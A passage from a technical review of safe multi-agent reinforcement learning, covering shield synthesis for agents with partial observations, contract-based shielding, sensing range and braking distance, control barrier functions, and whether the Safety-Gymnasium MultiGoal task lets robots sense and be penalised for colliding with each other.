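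The method works only if all agents can compute the same description of the situation, such as their positions relative to one another. Two robots that each know only their own position have no common description to use.

### Agents with different observations

Melcer and colleagues removed this requirement in 2024. Their newer method still begins with a central shield, which the agents never use directly, and proceeds as follows:

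1. The designer supplies a simplified model that includes every transition that can really happen, along with the observations each agent may receive in each state.
2. The backward calculation produces the central shield, a set of safe joint actions for every state. If a starting state has no safe joint action, the method stops.
3. For every state, the algorithm lists all the ways to divide the safe joint actions into separate sets, one per agent, that can't be enlarged without becoming unsafe. It starts by allowing everything. Whenever it finds an unsafe combination, it makes one new version per agent, each with that agent's part of the combination removed. At a crossing where two robots may not both go, this gives two options: A may go or wait while B waits, or the reverse.
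4. The algorithm chooses one option for each state.
5. For each observation, an agent may take only the actions that the chosen options allow it in all the states where it could receive that observation.

Step 4 is difficult because a poor choice in one state can leave an agent with no action in another state that looks the same to it. Choosing arbitrarily is fast but often fails, and trying every combination is impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues therefore translate the choice into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. The formula requires that every state has a chosen option, that an agent loses any action its chosen option excludes, and that every observation leaves at least one action.

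One theorem shows that shields meeting the method's conditions always leave the agents a legal joint action, so the agents never get stuck. Another shows that any successful division of a correct central shield is also correct. If the solver finds no solution, a shield may still exist for agents with longer memories, so the designer can rerun the method with a few past observations included.

In step 1, the designer must judge how far to simplify. For collision avoidance, the designer may treat all arrangements with the agents at least ten squares apart as one state. Merging all arrangements with the agents at least two squares apart could make the problem unsolvable, because the model would no longer show when a distant agent is about to come near.

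### The flashlight task

The 2022 method could not handle agents that observe each other only within two squares. On one such map with random starting positions, unshielded agents committed about 113 violations per 100 test runs, and the 2024 shields prevented all of them. The arbitrary choice in step 4 was good enough on that map, but not in the *flashlight* task, which Melcer and colleagues designed to be harder.

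Two agents cross an open grid and can observe only the squares next to them. They have to move at every step, so they cannot stay safe by standing still. Each agent has a flashlight that lets the agents observe each other from up to five squares away for one step, then takes several steps to recharge. An agent therefore has to act to get information about the other, and has to make that information last until the flashlight recharges.

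*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024) explains why a shield needs memory here. Just after the light has been on, the other agent can be in only a few places, so the shield can allow most moves. A step later, the other agent could be in many more places, so the shield must allow fewer moves. The table gives the average scores that Melcer and colleagues report on a six-by-six grid with random starting positions.

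| Steps to recharge | Local shields, no memory | Local shields, 1 past step | Local shields, 2 past steps | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 72.0 | 83.7 | 82.7 |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 67.1 | 81.6 | 83.5 |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 62.9 | 76.9 | 83.5 |

No shielded agents violated the rules, while unshielded agents did so five to seven times per 100 test runs. Memory matters more when the agents can use the light less often. Remembering two past steps adds 9 points when the light recharges in three steps and about 87 points when it takes six. The averages come from ten training runs each, and the lowest ones are imprecise, but the pattern is clear. However, memory increases the time needed to divide the shield, from less than a tenth of a second without memory to 3 seconds with one past step and 273 seconds with two.

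A central shield uses the full state but does not always produce better results than local shields. On a ten-by-ten grid with a recharge time of two steps, agents with a central shield scored 16.9, while agents with local shields and one step of memory scored 57.2. With a recharge time of four steps, the central shield did better, scoring 38.9 against −55.1 for the local shields. Melcer and colleagues found a similarly surprising result in their momentum task. They suggest that a local shield is stricter but consistent, while a central shield's rules seem to change at random during learning because it permits or blocks the same action depending on facts the agent can't observe.

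### Tracking the possible states

Remembering a fixed number of past observations is a crude form of memory. Shields for single agents use a better one, a list of all the states the agent could be in. After each action and observation, the shield updates the list to include only states that the agent could have reached from a state on the old list and that are consistent with the new observation. It then allows an action only if it is safe in every state on the list.

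The drawback is the number of possible lists, since twenty states already have more than a million non-empty subsets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) reduces the problem by dividing the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computing a smaller shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so that the shield can check whether leaving is safe. This kept an agent safe in environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle. The method is still for one agent, and would model another robot only as a moving obstacle.

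Yang and Yoshida use similar lists for several agents that cannot communicate. The designer begins by describing how the whole system should behave, in a small formal language. A description can require the next state to belong to a certain set, choose how to continue depending on the present state, repeat itself, or end in success or failure. A program then converts the description into local shields in three stages:

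1. It builds an automaton that records how far the agents have progressed through the description.
2. It builds a global shield, which receives the true state. At each step this shield finds the joint actions that lead into the required set and selects the largest group of separate action sets whose combinations all qualify.
3. It builds a local shield for each agent, which receives only that agent's observations. The local shield lists every condition that the global shield could be in, and allows the agent an action only if the global shield would allow it in all of them.

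If no action passes this test, the local shield has failed, meaning that it can't offer the agent anything guaranteed to be safe.

### Blind agents

The approach works even for the two "blind" agents, which no shield without memory can keep safe. The designer specifies that if the agents start in a particular arrangement, they must pass through three further arrangements in order, ending with both agents at their targets. Any other start counts as failure. At the first step, each local shield allows only moves that lead to the first of the three arrangements. The agents observe nothing that confirms they are there, but no allowed move could have taken them anywhere else. The shields can therefore allow the moves that lead to the second arrangement, and then the third. Yang and Yoshida checked the result with PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in such models. The probabilities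 of a collision and of a shield failure were both zero, whatever policies the agents used.

The designer makes up for the agents' missing observations by supplying the known start and the sequence in advance. The method does not protect against a mistake in either. If a wheel slips, or a porter has parked one robot a metre to the left, a blind robot will keep following a plan that doesn't match the robots' actual positions. The designer could add slipping to the model, but then the number of possible arrangements would grow with each step, and soon no move might be safe in all of them.

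### Path-finding with different view radii

Yang and Yoshida's tests with randomly moving agents also covered a wider view and teams of three. The conservative shield has a single instruction, to remain in a safe state, and allows only moves that are harmless in every safe state. The permissive shield has a separate branch for every combination of observations, so it allows any move that is harmless in all the states that fit what the agents observe. The table shows the fraction of runs in which all agents reached their targets and the fraction in which the permissive shield failed.

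| Agents and grid | View radius | Arrived, no shield | Arrived, conservative shield | Arrived, permissive shield | Permissive shield failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 on 4×4 | 0 | 0.273 | 0.046 | 0.295 | 0.325 |
| 2 on 4×4 | 1 | 0.273 | 0.055 | 0.906 | 0.000 |
| 2 on 4×4 | 2 | 0.273 | 0.051 | 0.929 | 0.000 |
| 3 on 3×3 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.292 | 0.363 |
| 3 on 4×4 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.006 | 0.256 | 0.414 |
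| 3 on 4×4 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.533 | 0.022 |

Without a shield, up to 99 per cent of runs ended in a collision. With either shield, there were no collisions in any row. Poor observation therefore kept shielded agents from completing their task but did not make them collide. A benchmark that reported only collisions would show no difference between shielded agents that observe two squares in every direction and those that observe nothing.

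The useful radius depends on how crowded the grid is. For two agents, nearly all the benefit comes from observing the neighbouring squares, and a second ring adds about two percentage points. For three agents on the same grid, the second ring doubles arrivals and cuts shield failures from 41 per cent of runs to 2 per cent. The conservative shield never fails, but a wider view hardly helps it because it gives the same instruction for every observation.

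A shield failure should not count as a safe outcome, though. It is a separate category in the experiment, but a real robot has to do something when its shield allows no action, and even stopping may not be safe if another robot is about to drive into it. The failure rates may also overstate how much the agents lose by observing less. The global shield always selects the largest group of action sets, without checking whether that choice will conflict with choices in states that look the same. This is close to the arbitrary choice that Melcer and colleagues found inadequate. Yang and Yoshida propose trying a SAT solver in future work, which might eliminate some of the failures without any change in the view radius.

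The experiments are small, with two or three agents and at most 16 squares in the reported table. They count a collision only when two agents end a step on the same square, so agents can swap places without colliding, although two robots in a narrow corridor could not. Yang and Yoshida also trained agents, but only in pairs on a three-by-three grid with a view radius of 1. Those agents arrived most often with the permissive shield, whether they had trained with it or received it afterwards. With the conservative shield, training barely improved on random choice.

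All these methods need a model, and writing one is error-prone. Melcer and colleagues report that several versions of their 2022 models contained "subtle but serious bugs". In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis train neural networks to predict which individual actions are safe, so the designer needs neither a model nor a written safety rule. The learned shields greatly reduce violations but do not rule them out, and the method assumes that every agent observes the full state.

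### Promises between agents

Observing another agent's position does not reveal what it will do next. A shield that allows for every possible action of the other agents can therefore leave its own agent with no useful actions. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that separate shields, each computed from one agent's part of the model, together keep the whole system safe. They note that the theorem is often of little practical use because such shields may not exist. To address this, they put the agents in order and let each one rely on guarantees from those before it.

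Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do not use the order. Their *contract* gives every agent a promise to keep, and all the agents may rely on one another's promises at once. In one of their tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until someone reaches the goal. The runner's shield receives information about whether each door is open, but an open door does not guarantee that the holder will stay. Without promises, the shield has to keep the runner out of the doorways. If the holders promise not to leave their plates before the goal is reached, the runner can cross.

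Promises that depend on each other could be circular, with each agent safe only if the others are. To prevent this, a program checks each contract as a whole before training. The promises together must imply the safety rule, and from the starting state onward, each agent must always have its own set of actions such that any combination of choices from these sets keeps every promise. In the largest tasks, the program examined up to 12,001 candidate contracts and approved up to 390. During training, a selection procedure tries the approved contracts and favours those that earn the team more reward. It switches contracts only between runs, so safety never depends on which one it picks.

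Adalat and colleagues tested six cooperative tasks. In three of them, including the one with the doors, no set of separate shields can enforce the chosen rule without promises. Where separate shields were possible without promises, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields and came close to the results of a centrally controlled team.

The underlying model assumes that agents observe the full state, so contracts do not solve the problem of limited observation. Adalat and colleagues do state that each decentralised agent would need to be able to work out its own allowed actions from the contract and its own history, although it need not know what the others are allowed to do. Yang and Yoshida's local shields are one way to act on incomplete histories, but their designer has to write the joint plan by hand, whereas Adalat and colleagues search for suitable promises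 automatically.

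## How far an agent must see, and what it must know about the others

In most of the grid worlds above, agents move one square at a time and have no momentum, so a view of one or two squares is often enough to avoid collisions. A hospital robot, however, keeps rolling after it starts to brake, so if it detects another robot too late, no shield can prevent the crash. Its *sensing range*, the greatest distance at which it can detect another robot, therefore has a minimum safe value that depends on how fast the robots move and how well they brake.

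### Braking distance

Suppose robots A and B approach head-on at 2 m/s each. Each needs 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². A robot covers 1 metre while reacting. Braking from speed v at rate a takes another v²/(2a) metres, which is also 1 metre here. Each robot therefore travels 2 metres before it stops. If they must stay 0.5 metres apart, they have to notice each other at 4.5 metres. In general, the minimum range is

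R = d + (v_A·τ_A + v_A²/2a_A) + (v_B·τ_B + v_B²/2a_B)

where d is the required gap and τ is a robot's reaction time. The reaction time has to include the wait for the next sensor reading. If the scanners update only every half-second, each robot may travel another metre before it reacts, and the minimum range rises to 6.5 metres.

Speed matters most, because braking distance grows with its square. The robots need 12.5 metres at 4 m/s but only 2 metres at 1 m/s. The three-metre sensors in the hospital corridor are therefore adequate only up to about 1.45 m/s. A benchmark designer who chooses the top speed and the sensing range separately can easily create collisions that no policy could avoid at full speed. Agents might still learn to drive slowly, but the benchmark would then partly measure whether they had discovered the speed limit their sensors impose.

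Ahmad and colleagues assume that each safety condition holds when another agent first comes into view. A sensing range of at least R also justifies this assumption for two robots that meet head-on and both brake.

A filter can also limit a robot's movement to the area its sensor covers. In *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a filter that predicts a robot's next position before each move and draws a safety disc around that position. The filter accepts the move only if the whole disc lies within the range of the robot's laser scanner and clear of everything the scanner has detected. In simulation, teams of five to eight robots had no collisions in 100 trials per team size. But the share of trials in which every robot reached its target fell from 88 per cent with five robots to 68 per cent with eight,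 mainly because of crowding near the targets. The check uses the scanner's current readings, so it does not account for where a moving neighbour will be next. A collision rate of about 3 per cent could also produce 100 trials without a collision.

### A robot that does not stop

The 4.5 metres include 2 metres for B to brake. If A can only brake and B keeps driving, B will hit A even after A has stopped, so no sensing range is enough to prevent a collision.

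A longer range helps if A has somewhere to go. On an open floor, A could move 1 metre sideways in 1 second by accelerating at 2 m/s². Including its reaction time, this takes 1.5 seconds, during which the robots come 6 metres closer. A must detect B at least 6.5 metres away to be out of the way before the gap falls below half a metre, provided that B holds its course. In the corridor, A can only move aside in the bay. If A is 10 metres short of it and B is coming from the other side at the same speed, B has to be more than 20 metres away for A to get there first. The range A needs then depends mainly on the floor plan, and good brakes hardly reduce it.

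### Control barrier functions

The formula for R covers only a head-on meeting. On an open floor, robots approach one another from all directions and at changing speeds, so they need a rule that they can apply many times a second. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, build one from a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At every moment, the robots must choose accelerations that satisfy

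dh/dt ≥ −γh³

where γ is a positive constant. When h is large, the robots may reduce it quickly. As h approaches zero, they must reduce it more and more slowly, and at zero they may not reduce it at all. If h is not negative at the start, it therefore never becomes negative. Other versions replace γh³ with a different increasing function that is zero when h is zero.

For robots A and B, Wang and colleagues use

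h = √(2(a_A + a_B)(D − d)) − w

where D is the present distance between the robots and w is the speed at which they are approaching each other. The square root is the highest approach speed that they could still brake away in the space left, so h is the margin between that speed and the actual one. The robots in the example approach each other at 4 m/s and can brake at a combined 4 m/s². Their margin is about 1.7 m/s when they are 4.5 metres apart, and zero at 2.5 metres. The formula for R gives the same 2.5 metres if the reaction time is zero. The barrier function assumes instant reactions, so a designer has to add the 2 metres by which the gap shrinks while the robots react.

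A robot usually also has a goal to reach, so another program computes an acceleration toward it. The safety program then finds the closest acceleration that satisfies the condition for every nearby robot. The robots need no central computer, because each pair can divide the work of avoiding each other in proportion to their maximum accelerations. Each robot needs to know the other's position, velocity and maximum acceleration, and it relies on the other to do its share.

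In a simulation, 20 robots on a circle each had to swap places with the robot opposite. They did so safely with and without central control, but without it they slowed down much more near one another and took longer. But with 100 robots, each round of calculation took 238 milliseconds on a central computer and 8 milliseconds when each robot did its own.

### The radius beyond which a neighbour does not matter

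A robot in a team of 100 does not have to track the other 99. Wang and colleagues prove that it can ignore any robot farther away than

R_N = d + (∛(2(a + a_max)/γ) + v + v_max)² / (2(a + a_min))

Here a and v are the robot's own maximum acceleration and speed, a_min and a_max are the lowest and highest maximum accelerations in the team, and v_max is the team's highest top speed. The proof covers the worst case, in which the two robots are approaching at top speed and accelerating towards each other as hard as they can. Beyond this radius, h is so large that it cannot fall faster than the rule allows even in that case, so the pair satisfies the condition whatever the robots do, and neither has to check it.

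For robots like A and B, with a top speed of 2 m/s and γ = 1 (in metres and seconds), the radius is 5 metres. A larger γ shrinks it towards 2.5 metres. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing γ so that the radius fits within the robots' sensing range. With three-metre sensors, γ would have to be about 76. Raising γ to make up for a short sensing range is risky, because a large γ lets the robots rush towards the edge of the safe set and brake hard at the last moment, which leaves little room for a late reading or a slippery floor.

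A designer can use the theorem to determine which robots an agent can safely leave out of its observations. The theorem does not guarantee the agent's safety if a robot inside the radius does not brake.

### Several neighbours at once

Pairwise rules can contradict each other. Suppose one robot approaches A from the left and another from the right, and neither will stop. A could escape the first by moving right or the second by moving left, but it cannot do both. There may therefore be no acceleration that satisfies every pairwise condition, even if A sees both robots perfectly.

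Wang and colleagues solve this for robots that can stop. They use a stricter barrier function, which keeps enough space between robots for all of them to brake to a stop. If a robot finds no acceleration that satisfies all its conditions, it brakes as hard as it can and waits. The extra space makes the robots more cautious. In a test with two robots, the stricter function overrode their preferred movements for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary function.

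*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated air taxis that cannot stop and wait, because they must fly at 30 m/s or faster, and that turn only slowly. In one example, three of them converge. Any two could avoid each other if the third were absent, but together they come closer than the permitted distance, even though all three try to keep apart. Control theorists call such a situation a *leaky corner*. It satisfies every pairwise condition but lies outside the set of states that are safe for the group. In principle, a designer could compute the group's safe set by treating all the aircraft as one system, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of aircraft grows.

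Choi and colleagues instead try to keep aircraft out of these situations. They define a *conflict range*, beyond which an aircraft can avoid another one whatever the other does. If no more than one neighbour is within this range, the aircraft can coordinate with that neighbour while the rest stay away. The analysis requires agents to observe farther than the conflict range, and Choi and colleagues recommend this as a guideline for designing robots' sensors. For air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, they give a conflict range of 4,600 feet (1.4 kilometres) and an observation range of 5 kilometres.

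The 1-metre conflict range given for small drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart looks too short for their top speed. Two drones flying at each other at 1 m/s each would use up the spare half-metre in about a quarter of a second, and they can brake at only 0.5 m/s². The range seems to suit their usual speed of 0.5 m/s, at which two drones that start braking 1 metre apart stop exactly 0.5 metres apart. A designer who wants to guarantee separation should calculate the range from the agents' top speed.

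During training, Choi and colleagues penalised agents when more than one neighbour was approaching within the conflict range. They also applied a safety filter that dealt only with the most urgent neighbour at each step. In a simulation of eight air taxis merging into one route, training with both the penalty and the filter, rather than the filter alone, cut near-collisions from 0.042 to 0.021 per cent of recorded steps and average travel time from 618 to 451 seconds. Where two routes crossed, the penalty cut near-collisions from 0.129 to 0.056 per cent.

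Near-collisions still occurred even though the agents observed several times farther than the conflict range. The theoretical result covers only one aircraft's point of view, and that aircraft's neighbours may still interfere with one another when they manoeuvre. A wide view gives agents time to avoid a leaky corner, but their policy must also use that time.

### Velocity, size, braking and intention

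An agent often needs to know another agent's velocity as well as its position. Suppose A and B are 3 metres apart and both are moving at 2 m/s. If they are approaching head-on, they cannot avoid breaking the half-metre rule. If A is following B, a gap of 1.5 metres is enough even if B brakes without warning, because A travels only 1 metre farther than B, the distance it covers while reacting. A can estimate B's velocity from two successive positions, as the agents with momentum did in the work of Melcer and colleagues, but it has to remember the first position and wait for the second.

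A also needs to know how much space B takes up. If A's sensor measures the distance to B's nearest surface, the reading already accounts for B's size, at least on the side that A can see. If the simulator reports the distance between the robots' centres, A must know their dimensions and, for long vehicles, which way they are facing. Two model cars 16 centimetres long and 8 centimetres wide touch at a centre distance of 16 centimetres when nose to tail, but at 8 centimetres when side by side.

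Braking ability is easy to forget because it is not visible. If B is carrying a heavy load and brakes at only 0.5 m/s², it travels 5 metres before stopping, and the robots need to notice each other at 7.5 metres instead of 4.5. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) addressed this for teams that mix agile and cumbersome robots. The robots do not know in advance how their neighbours move, so each estimates this from local observations. If a benchmark's robots are identical, its designer can build this information into the policies instead, but the policies may then fail if a slower robot joins the team.

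The most important thing to know about B's intentions is whether B will yield, because a sensing range of 4.5 metres is enough if it does and no range is enough if it doesn't. Choi and colleagues therefore describe two filters: a cooperative one, which assumes that both agents will act to avoid a collision, and one that protects an agent against the worst action its neighbour could take. An agent that can't tell whether its neighbour will cooperate must use the second filter to be safe, and will often give way needlessly.

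It also helps A to know where B intends to go. If B is about to turn into the bay, A need not slow down, but a distance sensor cannot detect B's intention to turn. A can sometimes predict B's movements from its past ones. *Situational Awareness for Safe and Robust Multi-Agent Interactions Under Uncertainty* (Alcorn and Hammad, 2025) trains a neural network to do this on a grid. By the paper's measure of risk, an agent could rely on the network's predictions for up to seven steps. The other agent followed a fixed policy and did not react, so its movements were easier to predict than they would be if both agents were adapting.

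### Six driving policies

An agent may receive enough information to avoid a collision and still fail to learn how. Xu, Hu and Alrifaee (2024), in *SigmaRL*, compared six policies for simulated model cars with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. One policy received the observations they considered best, including the car's own speed, its distances to the lane boundaries and centre line, and a few points on the path ahead. It also received the positions of the four corners of each of two surrounding cars, along with those cars' velocities and distances. The other five policies each had one feature changed or left out.

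Xu and colleagues trained every policy with four cars at one intersection. They then tested each one on a larger map that included this intersection, at a different intersection, at a motorway on-ramp and at a roundabout. Each test consisted of 32 one-minute simulations with 6 to 15 cars. The table shows the percentage of time steps with a collision between cars, and the average speed at the roundabout.

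| Observations | Larger map | Intersection | On-ramp | Roundabout | Speed at roundabout (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recommended features | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Fixed bird's-eye view instead of the car's own viewpoint | 4.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Other cars' position, heading and size instead of corners | 0.56 | 1.33 | 0.55 | 2.10 | 0.65 |
| No distances to other cars | 0.92 | 2.42 | 3.56 | 4.78 | 0.70 |
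| Points on lane boundaries instead of distances to them | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| No distance to the centre line | 0.62 | 1.76 | 2.56 | 3.59 | 0.72 |

Leaving out the distances to other cars raised the collision rate from 0.10 to 2.42 per cent at the intersection and from 0.26 to 4.78 per cent at the roundabout. In a one-minute simulation of 1,200 steps, the roundabout figures amount to a rise from about 3 to 57 steps with a collision. The policy still received the corners of the other cars, from which it could largely have calculated the distances. Replacing the corners with position, heading and size also made collisions many times more common, although the corners can be calculated exactly from those numbers.

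The form of an observation therefore matters as well as its content. In theory, a policy can compute anything that follows from its input, but a small network trained for about a million steps may not learn the calculation. Agents that keep colliding might do much better with the same facts in a more convenient form, so a benchmark designer can't conclude from the collisions alone that they lack information.

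The size of these effects is uncertain, however, because Xu and colleagues trained one policy for each kind of observation, and reinforcement learning can give noticeably different results when repeated with the same settings. For example, leaving out the distance to the centre line, which is not about other cars, raised collisions between cars at the intersection from 0.10 to 1.76 per cent. Cars that stray from their lane may hit others more often, but the increase could also be partly due to chance. Several training runs for each kind of observation would help to tell these explanations apart.

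The bird's-eye policy had the fewest collisions in three of the four settings because it barely moved. Its average speed in those settings was 0.06 to 0.07 m/s, less than a tenth of the maximum. On the larger map it drove at 0.43 m/s, and cars collided with one another in over 4 per cent of steps and with the lane boundaries in nearly 22 per cent. Xu and colleagues excluded this policy when they marked the best results in the three slow settings. They also point out that cars that never move get zero on their overall score, which combines collisions, lane keeping and speed. At the intersection, all six policies scored worse than zero.

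### Studies that vary the sensing range

Alcorn and Hammad tested the effect of sensing range by varying an agent's view radius from 0 to 7 squares. The agent had to cross a grid with obstacles and one other moving agent. The number of collisions in 500 runs stayed roughly constant across radii, both for an agent trained by reinforcement learning and for one that used a game-theoretic rule. Collisions depended much more on grid size, which ranged from 15 to 100 squares per side.

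The design could explain this result. The agents move one square at a time and have no momentum, so, like the grid agents that observed two squares, they can still avoid at close range any collision that a longer view would reveal. The benefit of sensing should therefore appear between radius 0 and radius 2, and the braking formula predicts a flat line from 2 to 7.

The lack of improvement at the shortest radii is more surprising. One possible reason is that two agents on a large grid seldom meet. By a rough estimate, two agents following random paths across a 100 by 100 grid would land on the same square at the same time in only three or four of 500 runs, so better sensing could prevent few collisions. On a 15 by 15 grid, the same estimate gives about 22 runs, which leaves more room for improvement. The count also includes collisions with obstacles, which may hide a change in collisions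 between agents.

The policy may also have made poor use of what it observed. The agent follows the shortest path until the other agent comes into view, then switches to its learned policy. That policy's input records only whether each square is empty or occupied, so it does not distinguish a moving agent from an obstacle. A radius of 7 gives it 225 squares to interpret, while a radius of 1 gives it 9. The agent also cannot wait for the other to pass, since it can only move up, down, left or right. The study mostly covers conditions in which sensing range should matter little, so it does not establish that range is unimportant for safety. A fairer test would use more agents, faster movement or narrower passages. In Yang and Yoshida's shield experiments, for instance, a second ring of visible squares hardly helped two agents but doubled the success rate of three.

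*DARRMS* (Alcorn and Hammad, June 2026) studies simulated vehicles with momentum. It distinguishes a vehicle's observation radius, which depends on its sensors, from its *attention radius*, within which it takes others into account when planning. The algorithm adjusts the attention radius according to risk and uncertainty, to save computing power when little is happening. In 500 random scenarios, each with three cooperating vehicles and one independent one, the adjustable radius averaged 90.29 metres and cut computing use by more than half compared with a fixed radius of 100 metres, but average travel time rose from 30.2 to 32.2 seconds.

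These results support the claim that vehicles can save resources by ignoring distant traffic, as the neighbourhood theorem suggests. They do not show that the vehicles remained equally safe. Alcorn and Hammad name collisions as a key measure but report no collision rates for the 500 scenarios, only that no collision occurred in one symmetric scenario. The average radius of 90 metres also does not show how small the radius was when vehicles came close to each other, when a short radius could be dangerous.

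Other comparisons change the learning method along with the range. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, Du, Gou and Cai (2025) trained agents in a square arena 4 to 7 units wide to reach their goals without colliding. The agents sensed and communicated only within 1 unit. With six agents, the better version of their method had an average collision cost of 4.1 per run, compared with 14 to 25 for methods that gave every agent global information. But another method with the same one-unit radius had a collision cost of 11.7, so much of the difference must come from how the agents processed and learned from their observations. To measure the effect of range itself, an experiment has to keep the learning method, the speeds and the number of agents fixed, retrain the agents at each range, and include ranges above and below the braking distance.

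## What safety benchmarks let agents observe about one another

Measuring how much inter-agent sensing matters for safety requires a benchmark in which agents can collide with one another, collisions incur a cost, and the experimenter can change the agents' sensors. Several well-known multi-agent safety benchmarks lack at least one of these features. In some, the agents are parts of a single body, so there is no other robot to hit. One task with separate robots includes collision avoidance in its description, but its documentation lists neither a cost for colliding nor a sensor that detects the other robot.

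### Two robots and two goals

MultiGoal is a task in the Safety-Gymnasium suite of Ji and colleagues. Two robots share a square floor with a red goal and a blue goal, and each earns reward only for approaching and reaching the goal of its own colour. Level 0 has nothing else on the floor. Level 1 adds eight hazard zones and one vase, and Level 2 has ten of each on a larger floor. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal* page, robots at Levels 1 and 2 must also avoid colliding with each other.

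The robots detect objects with a "pseudo-lidar", which imitates a laser scanner. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask* page, the simulator divides the space around the robot into 16 equal sectors and, for one kind of object at a time, reports how close the nearest one is in each sector. With the standard range of 3 metres, an object 0.3 metres away gives a reading of 0.9, an object 2.7 metres away gives 0.1, and an empty sector gives 0.

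At Levels 1 and 2, each robot has four of these sensors, one each for the red goal, the blue goal, the hazards and the vases. Together they supply 64 numbers. The robot also has sensors for its own motion. On Point, the simplest robot in the suite, these are an accelerometer, a velocity sensor, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, with three numbers each. None of the resulting 76 numbers gives the other robot's position, although the goal sensors show where it is heading.

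The page lists costs for a robot entering a hazard zone and, at Level 2, for touching or moving a vase. It likewise lists no cost for hitting the other robot.

MultiGoal may have been adapted from Goal, a task for one robot, which could explain why it leaves out the other robot. Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* page prints Goal's source code. The two tasks have the same floor sizes and the same numbers of hazards and vases at each level, and hitting the vase at Level 1 adds no cost in either. As documented, MultiGoal is essentially Goal with a second robot and a second goal. Goal needs no sensor for other robots and no cost for hitting them, so the designers may have carried over its lists of sensors and costs. The MultiGoal page gives no reason for the omission.

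Adding a sensor for the other robot would be easy. The function that produces pseudo-lidar readings accepts any list of positions, so a programmer could pass it the other robot's position and add the resulting 16 numbers to the observation. The lidar's range is even easier to change. Ji and colleagues double it from 3 to 6 metres with one line of code in the project's example of a custom task.

### What depends on the source code

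The BaseTask page describes a general design in which each type of object calculates its own cost and the task adds up the results. Robots are not among these objects, so the multi-agent version would need extra code to include a cost for collisions between robots. That version may have such code, and it may also have an extra sensor, so the documentation is not enough to establish how the program behaves.

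The documentation has wrongly given unlimited ranges for readings that the code restricts to between 0 and 1. The maintainers acknowledged the error when a user pointed out that the observations did not match, but the MultiGoal page still gives unlimited ranges for the observation as a whole and limits of 0 and 1 for each sensor. The lists of robots may also be incomplete. Safety-Gymnasium's *Agents* page lists only Multi-Point and Multi-Ant for this kind of task, but *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports experiments with a car version.

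That paper also gives some indirect evidence about the costs. It describes two constraints in MultiGoal, one for each robot, and both concern hazards. This fits the documented list, but the experimenters had changed the rewards and might have changed other things.

If MultiGoal's code has no collision cost, an algorithm could have zero cost even if its robots constantly bump into each other. Hiding the robots' positions from one another would then affect the cost only indirectly, for example when one robot pushes the other into a hazard. The meaning of published cost figures for MultiGoal therefore depends on whether the code has a collision cost.

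If the code penalizes collisions but provides no extra sensor, MultiGoal is a demanding test of acting on hidden information. Robots that start apart can avoid collisions by never moving, but then they won't reach their goals. The conventions that worked in the corridor are less helpful here. If the robots take turns, the parked one becomes an obstacle that the moving one can't detect. If each robot keeps to its own half of the floor, it can't collect goals in the other half, and it may start on the wrong side. Because the starting positions are random, the first robot to cross the floor always risks hitting the other. Under the test for strict constraints, two starting positions of B that look the same to A can require different moves from A.

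A positive budget would be easier to meet, because the robots can learn about each other from their observation histories. In the Goal tasks, a goal moves to a new random place as soon as the robot reaches it. MultiGoal may work the same way. If so, when the blue goal jumps, robot A can infer that robot B has just reached the goal's old position and will probably head for the new one. A can then stay away from the line between the two positions. The estimate gets worse if B takes a detour around hazards, but it may be good enough to keep collisions within a budget such as the 25 that Ji and colleagues use in their comparisons.

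If the code has both a collision cost and a sensor for the other robot, the task is ordinary collision avoidance, and only the documentation needs correcting.

A user can find out which case applies without training any agents. With two Point robots at Level 1, each robot's observation should contain 76 numbers if it has only the documented sensors, or 92 if it also has a standard pseudo-lidar for the other robot. To check for a collision cost, the user can place the robots in contact, well away from any hazard, and read the cost the simulator returns.

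### Shared landmarks and shared goals

Even with the documented sensors, two MultiGoal robots could locate each other if they exchanged readings. Each senses its approximate distance and direction to both goals, so the goals can serve as landmarks. If robot A is one metre from the red goal in the direction of the blue goal, and robot B is half a metre from the red goal in the same direction, they are half a metre apart. This works whenever both goals are within range of both robots, which is most of the time at Level 1, where objects start within a square three metres wide.

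When one policy controls both robots, it automatically receives information about each of them. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation*, the observation contains both robots' sensor readings, so the policy could learn to infer the distance between them. The paper's cost results are therefore weak evidence about robots that each act on their own readings.

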